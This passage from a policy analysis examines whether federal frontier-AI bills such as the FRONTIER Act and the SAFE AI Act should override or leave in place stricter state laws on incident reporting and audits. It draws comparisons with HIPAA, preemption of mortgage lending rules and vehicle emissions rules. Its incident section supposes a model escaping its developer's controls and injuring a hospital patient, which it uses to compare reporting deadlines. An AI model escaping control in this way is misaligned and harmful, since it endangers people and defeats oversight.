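Section 9 has no sunset, unlike the June draft's three-year bar. The federal duties have no sunset either, so they could not expire on schedule while the bar stayed in force. But states would regain their powers only if Congress passed another law.

Preemption would also begin before most of the federal duties take effect. Had the President signed the bill on January 1, 2027, section 9 would have applied that day. The Under Secretary would have had until June 30 to open the channel for incident reports, and large developers would have had until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The largest companies would have had to hire an IVO within a year of Commerce licensing the first one with room for clients. In the meantime, California could not have enforced its own framework and incident-reporting rules. A better match would keep each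 of a developer's state duties in force until the day its federal replacement takes effect.

Parshall identifies a longer-term risk. Companies could persuade a court that the bill's transparency duties violate the First Amendment, as xAI is arguing about AB 2013. Courts often strike down one part of a statute and leave the rest, and nothing in the bill ends preemption if those duties are struck down. States could then be barred from requiring disclosures that the federal government could not require either. Preemption would make no difference if the court's reasoning also invalidated the state laws, but a ruling against one badly drafted federal provision would not necessarily invalidate them. Parshall proposes adding a sentence to the bill that would end preemption if the federal duties are struck down.

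### The case for one federal set of reports

The simplest argument for a matched ceiling is that a developer should not have to describe the same risk to several governments. King argues that state laws could create duplicate reports or, worse, contradictory requirements that force companies to build different products for different states. The three existing laws are nowhere near that contradictory, since one published framework can satisfy them all.

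The savings from eliminating duplicates would also be modest. Under the normal quarterly schedule, a large developer subject to all three laws would send twelve summaries of internal risk a year, compared with four under the bill. Assessing the risk takes much more work than sending the same summary to two more agencies. The bill would not spare developers the strictest state requirements, since it adopts the 72-hour deadline of New York and Illinois and an annual audit much like Illinois's. The largest companies would have to pay for an IVO as well.

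The states' equivalence clauses could eliminate some duplicate reports without any preemption. The bill's 72-hour deadline and broad definition of an incident should meet California's and New York's requirements. Illinois's would be harder to meet, because the federal auditor would check only compliance with the framework, not incident reporting.

Federal expertise is a better reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the case for federal AI regulation is strongest for model development, a national industry in which the federal government is building unique expertise. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and could update them without another vote in Congress. A state emergency agency would struggle to hire enough specialists to do that work, and several states might ask the same few specialists to do it. But the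 bill appropriates no money for the new federal office, so it might not have the staff either. Carnegie also thought state experiments with transparency rules could be useful in the near term.

National security is another reason for a federal role. A leaked report on stolen model weights could help a foreign government, and each additional office that receives the report is another target. Commerce can also act on a report by suspending a model or by consulting agencies with classified information. These reasons justify central handling of the most sensitive reports more clearly than they justify displacing state duties to publish frameworks, which anyone can read. The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, so it does not treat sharing them with states as an unacceptable risk.

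The compliance-cost argument is most convincing as a prediction about future state laws. Congressman Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork," and the California proposal for auditors inside AI companies suggests that state laws will become less similar. But the federal bill also borrowed provisions from states whose laws differed. If Congress had enacted SB 53's terms as a permanent national ceiling in 2025, New York could not have shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours and Illinois could not have required an annual audit, so Congress would have had no state law from which to borrow either provision.

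### The reactions

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency and evaluation rules. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, says the group changed its position because the narrower clause leaves states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Nicholas Garcia, the group's senior policy counsel, also wanted binding rules for frontier models instead of voluntary ones. The new clause would still block light state transparency rules about catastrophic risk, which Public Knowledge accepted in return for federal duties on the same subject.

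Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged that the sponsors had fixed some of the June draft's problems but still opposed the preemption clause. Its president, Brad Carson, objected to the missing sunset and to states losing their laws immediately when the market for outside safety assessors would take years to develop. The group criticized the lack of any route for whistleblowers, and Carson questioned whether developers should decide for themselves that a dangerous model's benefits outweigh its risks. The IVOs would review that decision at the largest companies, but a developer would not need their approval to release a model.

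In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements were ready. TechNet, an industry group that represents technology executives, welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it.

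Bullock, who had judged that the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," but expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift." LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has since proposed revisions.

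## The November 2026 proposals: a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force

On November 19, 2026, Trahan reversed the preemption clause in section 9 of her FRONTIER Act. Less than six months earlier, she had backed a three-year bar on state laws about model development. The revised section would make the federal standards a minimum rather than a maximum, keeping stronger state standards and replacing weaker ones. Trahan released only a section-by-section summary that day and promised the full text later in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

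On the same day, three other House members, Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia), published an outline of a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy said it left room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the wording. The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

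The SAFE AI Act would go much further than reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

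Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills preempts stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

Trahan does not appear to have won her original partners' support for the revised bill. She said she was still talking with Jay Obernolte, but by December 4 he had not formally joined. In July, his office had listed four other sponsors: Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Neither Republican appears to have joined the revision, since Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Houchin would have to change her position to join, because in June she defended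 the sponsors' first draft as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to MeriTalk. Peters used nearly the same phrase in July, and it is unclear whether he or Subramanyam accepts a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force.

### When is a state rule "more stringent"?

Under a federal minimum, somebody has to decide whether a state's rule is stricter than the federal one, which is easy only when the two differ in one respect. Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report any loss of control of a model, while a state gives them 24 hours but requires a report only if somebody is hurt. The state's deadline is stricter, but its rule covers fewer incidents.

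A court that compared the two rules as wholes would have to weigh a broader definition against a longer deadline, with no guidance from either law. Comparing them part by part works better, because the state keeps its 24-hour deadline for injuries, the federal rule covers everything else, and the developer can obey both.

The best-known federal floor is the privacy rule under HIPAA, the 1996 federal health insurance statute. Roughly, it overrides a state privacy law only if that law is "contrary" to the federal rule and not "more stringent." A state law is contrary if nobody can obey both rules or if it is an obstacle to the federal law's purposes. If it is neither, both rules apply, whichever is stricter. A state law is more stringent if it meets any one of six criteria in the federal rule.

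What makes a law "more stringent" depends on the subject. For the use and disclosure of medical records, it is generally the law that allows less. For information owed to patients about how others use their records, it is the law that "provides the greater amount of information." For recordkeeping, it is the law that requires more detail or longer retention. For everything else, it is the law that gives the patient greater privacy protection.

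Congress could write a similar definition for AI incidents: "A State requirement is more stringent if it requires a report sooner, for a wider class of incidents, or in greater detail." The word "or" would preserve the 24-hour rule in the example. It would also preserve a state law that was weaker in every respect but one, so Congress should specify that only the stricter part remains in force.

It is harder to decide whether to copy HIPAA's first step, which displaces only state laws that are *contrary* to the federal one. A developer can nearly always file both a state and a federal report, so this test would displace almost no state reporting duties. That would avoid most litigation but give developers little relief from paperwork. Trahan's revision is meant to replace weaker state standards. If that includes standards a developer could easily obey alongside the federal ones, courts will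 have to decide which rule is stricter in many cases where both would simply apply under HIPAA's test.

HIPAA's criteria also have the advantage of all serving the patient, whereas AI incident reporting has to tell the public what happened while keeping dangerous details from attackers. If a state required developers to publish an account of a weight theft within a week, and federal law kept the account confidential until the developer had repaired the weakness, neither rule would be stronger for both purposes. Congress would have to decide which purpose takes priority. The simplest solution would be to let states require developers to give them more information, but to bar states from publishing what federal law keeps secret.

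Some of the requirements CAISI could impose under the SAFE AI Act would be even harder to compare with state law. For example, CAISI could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight." If one government required a person to approve every experiment and the other required a committee to review the results each week, a judge would have to decide which rule was safer to determine which was stricter. CAISI could also cap how fast a model's capabilities may grow. That would be easier to compare, because a lower state cap using the same measure would be stricter.

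### Court, agency or developer

Under HIPAA, the hospital usually decides first whether a state law is more stringent than the federal rule, and courts settle the question only when somebody sues. The Department of Health and Human Services considered issuing advisory opinions on particular state laws, but it dropped the idea from the final rule in 2000.

A Florida case shows that, under a federal minimum, a business may have to defy a state regulator to find out whether a state law still applies. Florida required nursing homes to give the records of dead residents to their spouses and certain other people. Some homes refused, believing that HIPAA forbade it, and the state cited them. In *OPIS Management Resources v. Secretary, Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled for the homes because the Florida law protected residents' privacy less than HIPAA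 did.

Congress used a different method in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers who pay electronically. A state law stays in force if it gives consumers greater protection than the Act, and a bank or a state can ask the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to decide whether it does. In 2013 the bureau found that the Act did not preempt Maine's rules on unclaimed gift cards but did preempt one Tennessee provision. If the bureau finds a state law inconsistent with the Act, a company that relies on the finding in good faith is not liable under that law, even if a court later disagrees with the bureau.

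For a frontier AI law, the equivalent agency would be the Commerce Department. Its staff would receive the reports, and it could decide whether a state rule is weaker than the federal one before an incident, when the answer is most useful. But Trump's 2025 executive order directed the same department to list onerous state AI laws. A hostile administration could find state rules weaker one after another, and the federal minimum would slowly become a maximum. The statute should therefore let states challenge each finding in court. Congress would also have to state clearly how much weight the department's view carries, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

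In an emergency, neither a court nor the department would rule in time, so the developer would decide. A cautious company would still send its incident report to New York or Illinois, because sending one more copy takes almost no effort and wrongly withholding it could cost $1 million. Disputes over audits or limits on release would be more likely to end in court, because complying with those is expensive.

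### One incident under a ceiling and under a floor

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, a large developer discovers that a model it was testing has escaped its controls and disrupted a hospital's network. A patient was injured, and others are still in danger. Suppose also that the three state laws have not changed and that a federal law with the incident duties of H.R. 9925 is fully in effect. Loss of control that injures someone is a critical safety incident under all four laws.

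The table compares the state laws alone with two versions of the federal law. The ceiling version is the original section 9, assuming it covers existing state laws. The floor version replaces weaker state duties, as Trahan now proposes.

| Who must be told | State laws alone | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | No duty | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 21 | No duty | Probably no duty |
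| New York's financial services office | Thursday, 9 a.m. | No duty | Thursday, 9 a.m., if New York's rule counts as stronger |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Thursday, 9 a.m. | No duty | Thursday, 9 a.m., if Illinois's rule counts as stronger |
| An authority able to respond to the danger | Tuesday, March 7, 9 a.m. | Only if other law requires it | Tuesday, March 7, 9 a.m. |

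Under the ceiling, the developer would write one report, in the form Commerce prescribed. State attorneys general who had opted in would still receive it, as Lori Trahan's office explains, but state emergency agencies would have no right to it. More seriously, Section 9's incident clause would displace the state duty to give a local authority the 24-hour warning while patients were still at risk. The developer would presumably call the hospital and the police anyway, but Congress should not rely on that when one sentence in the statute could preserve the duty.

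The federal minimum would preserve the 24-hour warning, since 24 hours is clearly stricter than 72. It would replace California's ordinary incident reporting duty, which is weaker than the federal one because it allows 15 days and covers fewer incidents. California could probably restore its duty with one amendment to SB 53 that shortens the deadline to 48 hours.

New York and Illinois are closer cases. Their 72-hour deadline matches the federal one, but they count a loss of control only if it hurts someone. However, the 72 hours can start before the incident is discovered, so if the federal period started only on discovery, the state rules would be stricter by hours or days. The two states could also argue that a duty to tell a second government is a stronger protection. If courts accepted this, nearly every state reporting duty would count as stronger, and the promise to replace weaker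 standards would have little effect.

A federal minimum that included HIPAA's first step would avoid these questions. The developer can obey all four laws, so all four would apply. Besides the 24-hour warning, it would owe five ordinary reports: one to Commerce, one to California, one to New York, and two to Illinois. Four of the five would be due by Thursday morning.

The reports would overlap heavily. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer could probably write one account and send it to every recipient.

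Now suppose the model disrupts the network but nobody is hurt. Like the Hugging Face hack, this event falls outside the state definitions unless it meets one of their other tests, such as a billion dollars in damage. If it falls outside them, the developer would have to report only to Commerce under either design, although attorneys general who had opted in could see the federal report. California could respond by broadening its definition at the next legislative session under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

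### Insurance, experiments and their cost

The main argument for a floor is that federal law may fail. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), written against the June draft, objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that "has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections." That history doesn't prove that a federal law would fail once passed. A more specific reason for caution is that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues note. A clause like the original section 9 would bar states from acting throughout that period. Under a floor, state laws would stay in force until the federal duties took effect, provided the statute compared those laws with federal duties already in effect.

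The same is true if a court strikes down the federal transparency rules or Commerce never hires enough staff to read the reports. Arguing for their bipartisan draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that a federal framework must survive "changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities." But a floor serves that purpose better than a ceiling, because an administration that weakens the federal rules cannot weaken the stricter state ones.

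Trahan's floor would provide less insurance against federal inaction than the SAFE AI Act sponsors seem to have in mind, because it replaces weaker state standards. A weaker state rule can do more good than a stricter federal one if only the state enforces its rule. California's 15-day rule would stay preempted even if Commerce ignored late reports. Congress could avoid this by restoring the state duty whenever the federal one is suspended or goes unenforced for a set period, although courts would struggle to decide what counts as unenforced.

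A federal minimum also lets states keep trying new rules, such as the 72-hour deadline and the annual audit, which federal drafters later borrowed. Ziosi and colleagues expect the way California implements its law to influence AI governance well beyond the state. If federal law blocked stricter state rules, Congress would have to judge proposals such as embedded auditors without first seeing a state try them.

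Opponents of a floor reply that some of these experiments would affect the whole country. A developer trains one model for all its customers, so the strictest state's rules on training would become national policy, and people elsewhere would have no vote on them. This objection is strong when the floor applies to limits on training and release. Under the SAFE AI Act, a state might forbid a model that federal evaluators had tested and found acceptable. *Durnell* would do little to help the developer, because that decision rested on a federal ceiling. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* would also weigh against a claim that the state was burdening interstate commerce.

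The objection is much weaker against reporting requirements, because a report to New York doesn't change the model that people use in Texas. Congress could therefore let states go beyond federal rules on reports and audits, but not beyond federal rules on whether a company may train or release a model. This would address Obernolte and Trahan's point that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," which is a good reason for a national rule but not for ending state reporting requirements.

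Duplicate reports do cause problems in an emergency. The engineers who understand what happened would be trying to contain the model while lawyers asked them to check several filings. Early facts are often wrong, and reports filed hours apart might contradict each other, giving an attorney general grounds to claim that one was misleading. Each office might also call with its own questions. These problems justify a common form, a shared deadline and a single federal contact for follow-up questions during the first few days, but not keeping the report from a state whose hospital is affected. The state equivalence clauses already solve part of the problem, since New York can accept a federal report if it receives a copy at the same time.

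A floor also has the political advantage of removing labor unions' objection to the June draft. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable. But because a floor leaves stricter state laws in force, it does not give the technology industry the main thing it hoped to get from federal legislation.

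### The Senate talks and the next Congress

Senators from both parties were negotiating a different deal that autumn, which would combine stronger federal powers with preemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that they might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

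*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report, describes a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

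This would serve the public better than the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal duties. The power to block a release would also go beyond the original FRONTIER Act, which would let Commerce suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. But a duty of care does not by itself require incident reporting. If the bill overrode state reporting rules without replacing them, officials might learn of a dangerous failure only after a lawsuit or a leak. The reports of the talks do not make clear whether "state AI laws" meant the three frontier laws or also laws on chatbots, hiring and privacy.

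Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a markup, where members amend and vote on a bill. By December 4 the talks had apparently not produced a bill, since Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier proposals in Congress, none of them from the Senate negotiators.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Thune will lose his power to schedule Senate votes and Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, so Republicans will no longer be able to bring a preemption bill to the floor on their own. Any bill that has not become law, including H.R. 9925, expires with the old Congress. Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, can introduce the revised version in its place. Obernolte could reintroduce the July text, but Democrats would decide whether it got a hearing.

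The new majority still could not enact a federal minimum alone. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that left stricter state laws in force. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Maloy's support shows that a federal minimum can attract a Republican, but the bill would need many more Republicans to pass.

Meanwhile, the White House is pursuing federal oversight without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those audits are based on voluntary commitments, which cannot preempt Illinois's audit law or any other state requirement.

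The change of control therefore adds more to the bargaining power of state law's defenders than to their vote count. If Congress passes nothing, SB 53 stays in force and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1. Developers and the White House need a statute to change that, and Democrats can now demand more in return for supporting one. Democrats also have a reason to compromise, because without a statute Commerce would have no general power to require incident reports or to stop a dangerous model before release.

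## Bank lending and vehicle emissions: when federal rules displace state law and then weaken

A federal ceiling, unlike a federal minimum, prevents states from setting stricter rules, even if the federal government later weakens or repeals its own. Mortgage lenders and carmakers have both operated under ceilings. In lending, the federal rules proved far weaker than the state laws they displaced. In vehicle emissions, the federal agency repealed its greenhouse-gas rules and maintained that states still could not regulate those emissions themselves.

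### State lending laws and the 2004 rule

American banks can choose their regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* says that a bank may get its charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Banks chartered by the OCC are called national banks.

In the 1990s, lenders began selling large numbers of subprime mortgages, which carry higher interest rates for people with weak credit. Some had terms that could trap a borrower, such as a penalty for paying early or a huge final payment, and some lenders never checked whether the borrower could repay. A 1994 federal statute, the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA), restricted the terms of mortgages with interest rates or fees above certain levels, but by the mid-2000s almost no lender made loans that expensive.

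North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modeled on the federal HOEPA. Eight of these laws covered no more loans than HOEPA did. The stronger ones also covered cheaper loans and often restricted more of their terms.

On August 5, 2003, the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, which included a subprime lender called First Franklin. A general rule followed on February 12, 2004, exempting all national banks and their operating subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending, on the ground that states may not "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's use of its powers. Congress had not voted on either the declaration or the rule. National banks still faced federal guidelines, examinations and orders, but these were less strict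 than the stronger state laws and much harder for outsiders to see.

In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), states also lost the power to require reports from national banks' mortgage subsidiaries. Michigan required mortgage lenders to register, file annual reports and open their books to state inspectors. Wachovia Mortgage, a subsidiary of a national bank, refused. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the company, holding that the National Bank Act protected the subsidiary from state supervision just as it protected the bank. The decision came on April 17, two weeks after New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy.

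### What happened to the loans

New Century was not a national bank, and state lending laws had applied to it throughout. Because it failed anyway, preemption should not be blamed for the whole mortgage crisis. A better test of preemption's effect is whether national banks made worse loans once the state laws no longer bound them.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) could test this because the 2004 rule freed national banks from state laws on a known date, while independent mortgage companies still had to obey them. The study covered about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. It counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. It compared the two groups of lenders before and after the rule, in states with and without strong lending laws, and adjusted for factors including credit scores, house prices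 and unemployment.

The clearest result concerns fixed-rate refinancing. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. For loans made after the rule, they were only 14 percent lower. The ratio between the two groups of states therefore rose from about 0.65 to 0.86, an increase of roughly 32 percent. Some of that increase reflected a market that was getting worse for everyone. Based on the published figures, the same ratio rose by about 10 percent among independents. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves an increase of about 20 percent, which is the estimated effect of preemption.

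Loan terms changed in the same direction. Before the rule, national banks' odds of including risky features in a fixed-rate refinancing loan were about two-thirds lower in states with strong laws. In 2005 and 2006, those odds were only 50 percent lower, while independents' lending changed less.

The other three kinds of loan give much weaker support. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the estimated effect was about 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and nothing for later ones. For loans to buy a home, national banks did about as well as the independents or slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest that state laws were laxer on purchases, and North Carolina's covered only refinancing. That would explain the results for purchase loans, but not for adjustable-rate refinancing.

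The sample is also limited to subprime and similar loans that lenders had sold to investors and that were still outstanding in December 2006, so it leaves out borrowers who had already lost their homes. Nearly a quarter of the loans came from California. Some national banks bought independent lenders during these years, so part of the change may come from risky lenders moving under a national charter rather than from the same banks lowering their standards. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that fewer than 2 percent of banks switched between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004, but that period ended just as the rule took effect.

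Preemption was probably not the main cause of the crisis. In states with strong laws, exempt lenders made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007, so states could still regulate the companies that made most of these loans. Dugan (2010), then head of the OCC, blamed low interest rates, investors' appetite for higher returns and a national habit of tolerating loose lending in good times. He had an obvious interest in that answer, but those causes were real. But the rule did increase the supply of credit. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani 2015) looked at states with lending laws, compared counties where national banks were strong with counties where they were weak, and estimated that preemption raised annual lending by 11 percent.

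For a frontier AI law, the main lesson of the banking case is that federal law can displace state rules over a much wider area than it regulates. HOEPA's restrictions applied to almost no loans, but the OCC's rule displaced state restrictions on nearly all of a national bank's mortgages. This left millions of loans with no binding state or federal rules of the kind the states had written.

### The partial return of state power

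Congress returned some of this power to the states in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A state consumer finance law is now preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, prevents or significantly interferes with their use of their powers, or conflicts with another federal statute. The OCC must judge state laws case by case and support its findings with substantial evidence. The act also ended preemption for national banks' subsidiaries, which overturned *Watters*. These provisions took effect on July 21, 2011, more than seven years after the OCC's rule and well after the foreclosures they might have helped prevent.

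Banks and borrowers then argued for more than a decade about what "significantly interferes" means. New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on money that homeowners set aside for taxes and insurance. Bank of America paid none, and customers sued. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank, reasoning that a state may not control how a national bank uses its powers, even if the burden is slight. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. It told the appeals court to compare the New York law with laws in the Court's earlier cases to judge how much it interferes with banking. The justices did not decide whether federal law preempts the New York law.

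Congress might have avoided some of this dispute by deciding in advance when a state may act. Instead, it left the OCC to displace state laws and then asked courts to decide which ones could return.

### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas standards

The Clean Air Act bars states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new motor vehicles. California may set its own standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy them (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2018). For decades, this gave carmakers at most two sets of rules. In 2025, Congress canceled several of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

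The EPA then repealed the federal rules, which legally depended on its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), announced on February 12 and effective on April 20, withdrew that finding and, with it, every greenhouse-gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines. The agency now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and concludes that global climate change is a matter for Congress. It also argues that the standards were futile, because eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would barely affect global temperatures.

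The repeal ended a reporting duty as well as the limits. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), manufacturers no longer have to measure or report greenhouse-gas emissions, even for vehicles they have already built. Rules on other pollutants remain.

In its final rule, quoted in the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath* (2026), the EPA says the Clean Air Act "continues to apply by its own force" to preempt state vehicle standards. On that view, California still needs a waiver to limit greenhouse gases that the EPA says the agency itself has no power to limit.

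Critics find the EPA's position incoherent. In *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission*, Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025) objected that the agency had not explained why states should be kept from regulating something the statute does not let the agency regulate. The EPA answered that it can still regulate a gas for its local effects. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, argued before the repeal was final that it might free states to regulate.

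On the text alone, the EPA has the better argument. The clause bars any state standard on emissions from new vehicles, whether or not a federal standard exists. The critics have to argue from purpose that Congress displaced state rules to make room for federal ones. A court could accept that, but judges who put text first would find it hard to do so. The states' best textual reply would be that if greenhouse gases are not air pollution under the Act, they are not "emissions" under it either. But the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that they are air pollutants under the Act, which weakens this reply even though it helps the states attack the repeal itself.

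Massachusetts, California and other states asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the repeal on March 19, 2026. In June, manufacturers warned that if the old standards came back, they would have to take "drastic actions" to comply, including limiting sales of gasoline cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). Menton (2026), a critic of the motion, wrote in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that some 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, asked the court on July 29 to pause the case so that the EPA would redo its futility analysis. The case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

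### A clause that applies only while a federal standard is "in effect"

Congress wrote a different kind of clause for fuel economy. A state may not adopt a law related to fuel economy standards "when an average fuel economy standard is in effect," so the bar does not apply if there is no federal standard.

This clause has become important because the Justice Department relied on the fuel economy statute when it sued California over its vehicle rules on March 12, 2026. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so a limit on one is arguably a limit on the other. But in 2025 Congress had reduced the penalty for violating the federal standards for cars and light trucks to zero, while leaving the standards themselves in place.

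In *Does Federal Law Still Preempt State Standards Relating to Fuel Efficiency?* (Legal Planet, 2026), Berkeley law professor Dan Farber argues that a standard nobody can enforce may no longer be "in effect." He points out that the preemption clause already applies only to cars "covered by" a federal standard, so "in effect" must require something more. He also reasons that Congress plainly preferred state regulation to none, since it could have barred state standards whether or not federal ones existed, and did not.

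The argument is reasonable but far from certain, as Farber acknowledges. "In effect" could distinguish standards that now apply from those issued for future years. Congress also removed the penalties without repealing the standards, which suggests that it wanted them to keep some legal existence. Still, California can make an argument under this statute that the wording of the Clean Air Act does not support.

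### The 2023 order on training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, created the closest thing the United States has had to federal compute reporting. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President gather information from industry. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

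Commerce surveyed developers in 2024 and that September proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The federal duty ended faster than in either of the other cases, without rulemaking or a vote. But the order had not displaced any state law, so California did not have to ask a court whether it could act. Newsom signed SB 53 eight months later, and New York and Illinois followed.

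None of the three replaced the notices of training runs and details of computing clusters that the federal government had stopped collecting. States were free to act, which gave the public some protection when the federal duty ended but did not guarantee that any state would ask for the same information.

### A developer at 3 × 10^26 operations

A federal agency can also narrow a duty without repealing it. Suppose Congress enacts H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, and a company trains its largest model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company is a frontier developer under the bill, so it must publish a report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security then raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, which is more than the company used.

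The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Once a change that excludes a model takes effect, its developer would not have to file new federal reports on it. Commerce also could not suspend the model in an emergency, because that power covers only frontier models.

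The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. It directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, yet better algorithms can make a smaller training run as dangerous as a larger one used to be, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If an increase proved to be a mistake, only Congress could reverse it.

Once the threshold rises, a state could argue that it may require a safety framework and an audit for a model at 3 × 10^26. The company would still be in the group that Section 9 protects, which includes any company that builds or trains an AI model, however small. But two of the clause's three subjects, transparency and auditing, concern "catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a risk from a *frontier* model. The model would no longer be a frontier model, so by definition it could not present a catastrophic risk.

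The incident reporting part of section 9, however, is not limited to frontier models, so it would still bar a new state reporting duty. A state might then be able to audit the company's safety practices but not require a report when the model escaped its controls, a result the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

The company could make the *Geier* argument again on transparency and auditing. It could argue that the Under Secretary, by raising the threshold, decided that models of this size do not present catastrophic risk, and that a state regulating them would contradict that decision. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* helps the state, because the Supreme Court also held there that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop states from imposing liability for their absence. But the Coast Guard had only declined to act, and a formal finding that smaller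 models are safe enough would give the company a stronger case.

Existing state laws might avoid the problem. If section 9 exempts laws already in force, SB 53 would still cover the company, since California sets its own threshold. If section 9 displaces them, California would first have to win the argument about definitions.

Raising the bill's money thresholds would leave states less room to regulate. The models of a developer that fell below the new thresholds would still be frontier models, so states could not use the argument about definitions.

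### Wording that would prevent the gap

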